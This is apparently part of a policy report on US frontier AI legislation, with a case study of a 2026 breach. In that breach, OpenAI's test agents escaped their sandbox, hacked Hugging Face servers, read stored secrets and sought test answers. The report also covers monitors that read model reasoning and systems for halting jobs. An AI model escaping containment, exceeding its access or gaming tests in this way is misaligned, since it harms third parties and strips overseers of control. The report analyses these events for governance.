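The veto delayed and weakened the law. Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, which they delivered in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 one year after the veto. SB 53 kept the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. It dropped the duties on shutdown and audits and left the choice of safeguards to the companies.

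### Trading state laws for federal ones

Members of Congress had meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and urged Congress to require developers to disclose their testing methods instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

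President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI anyway (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

The next proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, offered concessions in exchange for preempting state law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had searched for months for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to a commentary by the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos moved her to support the bill.

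A House draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, it would have created federal safety rules and given the testing centre a basis in statute and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). That is about seven to ten times the centre's present budget, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts at $15 million and the Associated Press at $10 million.

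The draft was stricter on penalties and audits than the state laws it would have replaced. It allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and required audits twice a year (IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). Most early objections concerned what the states would lose. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office replied that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. But the federal government could have put any state's lawsuit on hold by filing its own case (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

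Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation. It also reports that a leading House Democrat undercut Trahan's plan.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how they narrowed preemption in the seven weeks after the draft. It had covered any state law on AI development, and now covers only laws on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

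The bill sorts companies by spending as well as revenue, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. This partly closes the gap that lets well-funded companies with few sales avoid SB 53's main duties, though a company with no product to sell would still avoid them.

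Large developers would publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit. Very large ones would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator that the government licenses. It would judge whether the framework reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, because people who agree about a model's abilities could still disagree completely about its benefits. But Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees an advantage in licensing evaluators, since Congress then doesn't have to write technical standards into law.

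The fines are much larger than those in the state laws but may still be too small. In the earlier example, a company gains $250 million by skipping a month of safety tests and has a 50% chance of being caught. At $1 million a day, the fine for thirty days would be $30 million, so the expected fine is $15 million. The daily fine would have to be about $17 million to offset the gain, unless a court found many violations at once.

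The most important power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

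This procedure would also limit the White House, because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. The administration used export controls and informal requests against Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 without any such procedure. Under the bill, it would have had to give written reasons and face a deadline, or rely on a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign adversaries. A president who already gets his way informally has good reason to prefer no statute. Trump wrote in September that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

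The sponsors knew the FRONTIER Act was a compromise. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but said he wanted one that "can actually pass this Congress". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it the day it was introduced.

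### September's rush and the Senate talks

The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

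In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products might threaten human survival. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then pressed their leaders for a vote on their bill, introduced almost a year earlier, to require the Energy Department to test advanced AI (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month, opponents blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board.

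The most powerful sponsors were in the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

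On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and there would be no committee vote before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz saying "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

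AI bills stalled partly because of obstacles that would have slowed any bill. Neither party had the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home for a six-week recess without a vote on AI.

Preemption made AI bills even harder to pass. Many Republicans insisted that a federal standard override state laws, and many Democrats and safety groups refused. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Each state law that passed therefore gave industry more reason to want a federal statute and Democrats more to lose by accepting one.

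### Three bills for the next Congress

Democrats won back Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that followed: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The table compares them with the July version of FRONTIER. A dash means the paper gives no date.

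| | FRONTIER, July 2026 | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Schiff (D) |
| Regulator | New official in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Licensed private organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations |
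| Power to block | Emergency orders for 45 or 90 days | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Commerce secretary can block a model judged unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval |
| State laws | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place |
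| Delay | 180 days for the main rules | – | Emergency powers almost at once, most other duties after 18 months | – |

In July, Trahan praised "a single, clear national standard", but by December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. Because of this change, Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She welcomed that it "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Some Republicans evidently care about their own states' power to legislate, which gives Democrats another way to win votes.

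It is also the most ambitious bill. The federal testing centre could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and could require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models did to others. Even supporters may wonder whether the centre could carry out these measures soon after such an unsettled year.

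All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors must introduce them again. Schiff introduced his on 3 December (Targeted News Service), too late for it to pass this year. It makes more sense as an opening proposal for 2027, when a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### How long a law takes

Johnson has said that earlier work had been "rendered obsolete", and texts in this field do go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act replaced the June draft after seven weeks, and Trahan had revised the Act by early December.

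The table compares how long each measure takes to go from proposal to being in force with how often new models are released. Anthropic released new versions of Opus, its flagship model at the time, in May, August and November 2025 and February 2026, on average 86 days apart. The last column shows how many releases would fit into each period at that pace. The figures for the SAFE AI Act use 1 July 2027, an optimistic date for it to become law.

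| Measure | First proposal | Duties apply | Months | Model releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 1 |
| Japan's AI act | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 2 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 4 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Mid-2024 | January 2026 | About 19 | 7 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 8 |
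| SAFE AI Act, most duties | November 2026 | January 2029 | 25 | 9 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 18 |

How long California and the EU took to set rules depends on where the count starts. California took 23 months counting from SB 1047, and the EU took less than three years counting from the first serious discussion of general-purpose models.

Except in China and Japan, at least four new models would be released before a law took effect. This matters less for the duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, which every version of FRONTIER since the June draft has included, so earlier work was only partly obsolete. A temporary order can also become outdated, since a 90-day suspension would last slightly longer than the average gap between Opus releases.

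The longest delay in the SAFE AI Act, 18 of the 25 months, is a waiting period after enactment that its drafters chose. Companies need time to comply and the centre needs time to hire, but New York gave developers about nine months after the governor signed the final text. Hashim and colleagues call the wait the bill's biggest problem. The emergency powers start early, which limits the danger, but officials would have to use them before the evaluation system meant to inform their decisions was ready.

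### Money and public opinion

In the legislative-threat model, a company can lower the chance of a law by lobbying, and AI companies have spent more on lobbying each year. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Campaign fundraising is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. These sums are small compared with the cost of delaying a major AI system, so the legislative-threat model implies that companies will keep spending.

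Companies also write bills. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A company may sincerely support regulation and still prefer a version that suits its business, so its public support is a poor guide to which rules it wants.

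Polls have mostly favoured regulation, but the results depend on how the question is worded. In 2024, groups on both sides of SB 1047 polled Californians about the bill. The state's Chamber of Commerce described a bill that would create a new regulatory agency and might make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and 28% were in favour and 46% against. The AI Policy Institute, which supports regulation, described a requirement for safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, and supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. The Chamber's wording was the more misleading of the two, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded nearly all small start-ups.

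Questions that state a trade-off are more informative. Gallup asked Americans in 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Respondents chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. Pew Research Center asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, and "not far enough" led by 58% to 21%. Hashim and colleagues report that a poll Transformer published in December 2026 also found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown in AI.

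These polls show which way people lean, but not how many would change their vote over AI. A member of Congress can safely ignore an opinion that 80% of voters hold weakly, but can't so easily ignore a well-funded primary opponent. Public opinion therefore doesn't explain why bills stall, and it hasn't been enough to get them passed.

### Whether soft commitments lead to law or replace it

Supporters of voluntary commitments often argue that these commitments become statutes, while critics argue that they displace statutes by making legislation look unnecessary. The American record contains evidence for both views.

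The safety framework is the best example of soft law hardening into statute. It began as a voluntary document. Three states have made it compulsory for large developers, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. Some legislators describe this process as their plan. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already testing models informally and that he wanted to "firm it up". Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, and Congress could then write some of them into law. In September, Schiff took up the companies' suggestion of independent monitors in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and his MONITOR Act relies on independent evaluators.

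Similar content is weak evidence that voluntary commitments shaped legislation, however, because proposed laws can also shape commitments. California's legislators put audits into a draft of SB 53 in July 2025, and Obernolte and Trahan put them into their bill in June 2026. Six companies then promised in September 2026 to hire outside auditors. We would expect the promise to follow the bills if companies volunteer to head off stricter rules.

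There is also some direct evidence that soft law displaces statute. Newsom cited the federal safety institute when he vetoed SB 1047. On 15 September 2026, Johnson argued against slowing AI by law, saying companies "can self-police". Two weeks later the White House accord put that idea into writing, on the same day that Everett and Gold reported the standstill in the Senate. Britain plans to pursue international principles before a bill.

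But the accord can't have caused the standstill, since the talks had already stopped when the companies signed, and the senators blamed disagreement between the parties. Johnson and Trump had also opposed legislation before the accord existed. Nor did the accord satisfy Congress, since members went on to produce the SAFE AI outline and the MONITOR Act, both stricter than anything before September. The summer's incidents and the election probably explain these proposals better than the accord does, which is a reason for caution about both claims.

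Soft commitments seem to have shaped what laws contain and sometimes given a reluctant official a reason to wait. California's year of delay is the clearest example. The federal delay is longer, as more than three years have passed since companies made their first White House commitments. But with this president and the Senate's voting rules, Congress might well have passed nothing even without those commitments. A better test will be whether, in 2027, members who say they support a law vote against one and cite the accord as their reason.

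### How the theories' predictions did

The theories of hard and soft law led to five predictions about frontier AI. The record so far supports some much better than others.

| Prediction | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governments that control their legislature pass binding rules sooner | Mostly wrong | Britain has a large majority and no statute; South Korea legislated in the middle of an impeachment |
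| Early statutes fix duties that age slowly and leave out tests | Mostly right | Frameworks and incident reports in three states; the EU left tests to a code |
| Companies keep cheap promises and weaken expensive ones | Mostly right | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it later held back new models |
| Binding rules demand less than voluntary ones | Partly right | California and New York require no audits; Illinois does |
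| Soft rules harden where governments agree and obstruct where they don't | Mostly right | Frameworks became law in states that shared an aim; Washington tried to block state laws |

The first prediction's failure matters most because it weakens the argument that governments use soft law when legislation is too difficult. In 2025 and 2026, Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress. The Senate's 60-vote rule still let Democrats block bills, but many of them wanted a law, and the strongest opposition came from the president and the speaker. American soft law in 2026 therefore reflected what the executive preferred at least as much as what it could get through Congress. Britain's government faced fewer obstacles and made a similar choice.

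The prediction about slowly ageing duties has one large exception. Nearly every statute defines the models it covers by the number of operations used to train them, and an exact threshold can go out of date. Legislators seem to have accepted this because they needed a test that companies could apply in advance, and those in California, New York and the EU provided ways to review or change the threshold.

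On the fourth prediction, the federal bills would require far more than any voluntary text, but none is law. The enacted state laws and the study of twenty jurisdictions fit the expected trade better, since governments put their precise definitions into non-binding documents. But the trade wasn't made with companies. SB 53's sponsors asked for less and so won over a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill.

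## One incident under several instruments: the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, while Congress was still discussing a draft federal law, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Almost every kind of instrument for governing frontier AI either applied or came close to applying, so the breach offers a rare chance to compare them on the same facts.

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, and had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to see everything the models could do. Many of the agents got onto the open internet without permission, and some attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find the test's answers there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed this. A research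 model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into a few accounts on other online services and into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done far more harm.

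### Warnings before the breach

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents overloaded one of its systems, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the agents' messages. Testing resumed after repairs, and within days the agents had breached Hugging Face.

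OpenAI admits that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI had worked on the problem of models cheating their way through a company's infrastructure, and that the difficulty of defending against it was one reason for leaving. It looks as if staff had the important facts but the people who could have stopped the tests did not. None of this proves that managers knew these particular tests were unsafe.

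Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the local police before it knew who was responsible, and announced it on 16 July. By OpenAI's account, its own monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, its staff traced the breach to its models on 20 July, and it told Hugging Face and the public the next day. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The date OpenAI discovered the breach matters because a duty to report usually runs from discovery.

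| Instrument | Whom OpenAI had to tell, and how soon | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own safety framework | Internal committees, with no public deadline | None without another law |
| Voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 | Governments and other companies, with no deadline | Public criticism |
| Government testing | Nobody | None |
| California's SB 53 | A state office within 15 days, if the incident qualified | $1 million per violation |
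| EU AI Act and its code | The EU's AI Office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide turnover, and orders to restrict a model |
| Computer-crime, consumer and nuisance law | Nobody, until an official demanded information | Damages, civil penalties and court orders |

### OpenAI's own promises

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, left a gap for models like this one. Its 2025 version required safeguards before the release of a model with "high" hacking ability, but required them during development only if the model reached the "critical" level. A powerful research model below that level could fall outside both requirements if no release was planned.

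OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and they would probably have caught the agents. The monitors covered many training runs but not the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT setup. OpenAI had no rule extending these precautions to internal tests, though adding one would have taken little effort.

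The White House commitments of 2023 were even less useful. OpenAI kept its promise to test for dangerous abilities even though it lost control of the agents during testing, because the commitments didn't specify how to run such tests safely. OpenAI had also promised to share information about risks. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. But the promise had no deadline and didn't define what to share, so an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI kept it.

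### Government testing looked at the wrong model

In voluntary testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that such models were increasingly able to sustain complex hacking operations for long periods. OpenAI (2026) cited this finding in its first statement on the breach and concluded that the ability carried over to real systems. The testing had therefore identified the danger correctly, though GPT-5.6 Sol did the smaller share of the damage.

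The institute's testing could not have stopped the breach, because the institute tests only what a developer chooses to give it, and the model mainly responsible was a research model. The American review under Executive Order 14409 has the same limit, since it is tied to a planned release, and its rulebook wasn't finished until about the start of August. Both schemes also measure what a model can do, but the July failure was in how the laboratory contained it. An inspector at the laboratory might have noticed the missing monitors, but neither government had the right to send one.

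### Two reporting duties

The breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and KQED reads the law as also excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

If SB 53 had covered near misses, a report on the 27 June alert would have been due by 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required it by 30 June, more than a week before the break-in. A report on what the team saw in late May would have been due by mid-June under either deadline. At least in this case, widening the definition of an incident would therefore have helped more than shortening the deadline. The state office has no power to stop a test, so the main benefit might have come inside OpenAI, where someone senior would have had to read and sign a report about facts that only one team knew.

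Under the EU code, which OpenAI had signed, a five-day deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July, about a week before the European Commission could fine anyone. The AI Act's exemption for testing before a model goes on the market fits the research model well, but GPT-5.6 Sol less so. OpenAI contrasted Sol with a "pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already available. Sol agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Sol's part was small, so it would be a narrow basis for a large fine, but it may still allow the Commission to act despite the exemption.

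### Lawsuits under older laws

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing access to it, without permission. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST also cites a civil law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

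Removing that defence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST will probably need the warnings from May and June to argue that the company understood what its agents might do and ran them anyway. OpenAI can reply that the people in charge had not understood the danger. LASST may also lack the right to sue, because the computer-crime law gives its private claim to the owner or lessee of the affected system, and LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and enforcement by victims is weak when the victim has reasons to stay on good terms with the company that harmed it.

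Bonta filed the state's own case in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, broke its internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

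The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can enforce it. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older. The facts he alleges overlap with SB 53's rules on published frameworks and misleading statements. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition.

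The penalties may help explain the choice. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum fine would be $80 million, about 14 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count one violation for each person misled, so misleading 100,000 customers could bring a penalty of up to $250 million. Judges often set penalties much lower than the maximum.

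Nuisance law offers a different remedy, a court order to remove the hazard. California counties used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after a court found they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing its dangers. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson, because it thought the state was stretching nuisance law to cover the sale of a product. OpenAI will probably make a similar objection, that an attack on one company doesn't interfere with a right of the general public. Bonta's answer is his count of 80 incidents, which lets him describe the testing as a continuing danger to anyone with a computer on the internet.

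Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' agents caused many other incidents, among them a false report to the Philadelphia police. If that is right, an order against OpenAI alone would not solve most of the problem.

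### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI changed its practices long before any court could have forced it to. It shut down the research model, encrypted it and restricted access to it. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to an August Axios report on the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. Eight days later, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to both the breach and the hacking ability of its unreleased Astra model.

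The new rules also extended monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. KQED reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions. At an even pace over the two and a half days that Bonta alleges the attack lasted, that is about 280 actions an hour, or 140 in 30 minutes.

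On 20 September OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October because, in a separate incident, another research model had gained limited access to the internet. This happened 25 days after the company published its fixes, so they had not solved the problem. However, OpenAI reacted much faster and more broadly to this smaller lapse than it had to the signs in May.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the rules now in place. Frontier models train without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the July rate, agents would take about three actions in that time.

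OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This should close the gap in the old framework, because a model now faces scrutiny even if the company never sells it. But OpenAI both writes the safety cases and judges them. In Britain's offshore oil industry, a regulator has had to accept operators' safety cases since the reforms that followed the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. California could enforce OpenAI's safety case process only to the extent that the company includes it in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

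### How fast each response came

The table counts days from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the breach to its models.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | 1 |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records | 15 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | 29 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one | 37 |
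| 29 September | California serves a subpoena, LASST sues, and six companies sign the Joint Commitment | 71 |
| October | The EU's AI Office asks OpenAI about the incidents | 73–103 |
| 16 November | California sues | 119 |

The voluntary steps came first and were unusually informative. OpenAI published a dated timeline, quoted its agents' reasoning, and admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded the kind of cheating that led to the breach. A prosecutor would have struggled to get this much in five weeks. But officials with legal powers also acted early. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) describes the letter from the fifteen states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, and Shopifreaks quotes Bonta saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". OpenAI may therefore have been open partly because it faced possible lawsuits.

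Speed did not guarantee that officials understood the event. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. OpenAI had never released it, which helped keep the model outside the tests and duties that apply at release.

### If OpenAI had refused

No law clearly required OpenAI to tell the public what its models had done. If it had kept quiet, Hugging Face and the police would have known about an attack but not who was behind it. Investigators might have traced the agents through the accounts they used on other services, perhaps after months of requests to each one. Meanwhile, there would have been no pause, technical report or outside review, because all three depended on OpenAI's consent.

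A subpoena doesn't depend on consent, but someone must first know whom to serve, and a company can still resist. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while the company says it has engaged constructively. He can ask a court to order fuller answers. Even this incomplete cooperation produced a new figure, more than 80 losses of control, which came out through the attorney general. In July OpenAI had reported "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed credentials. The two counts may cover different kinds of event, but the larger one is more useful to a regulator, and OpenAI hadn't volunteered it in its August account.

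OpenAI also had a strong reason to admit its role in July, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and concealment could have led to a worse scandal. A company has much less reason to disclose an escape that harms nobody outside it. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission, and the public heard about it three months later.

One breach is a poor guide to how often voluntary disclosure works, because only escapes that someone disclosed or detected can be studied. KQED noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how many others there had been. One case also can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's promises, because state investigators, pending bills and Astra's alarming abilities all put pressure on the company in the same weeks. OpenAI is also based in California, the only state whose frontier AI law was then in force, and had signed a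 binding agreement with its attorney general a year earlier. A developer in another country might have ignored all of these pressures. Because the harm was limited, the breach did not test the strictest part of SB 53, the duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent threat to life.
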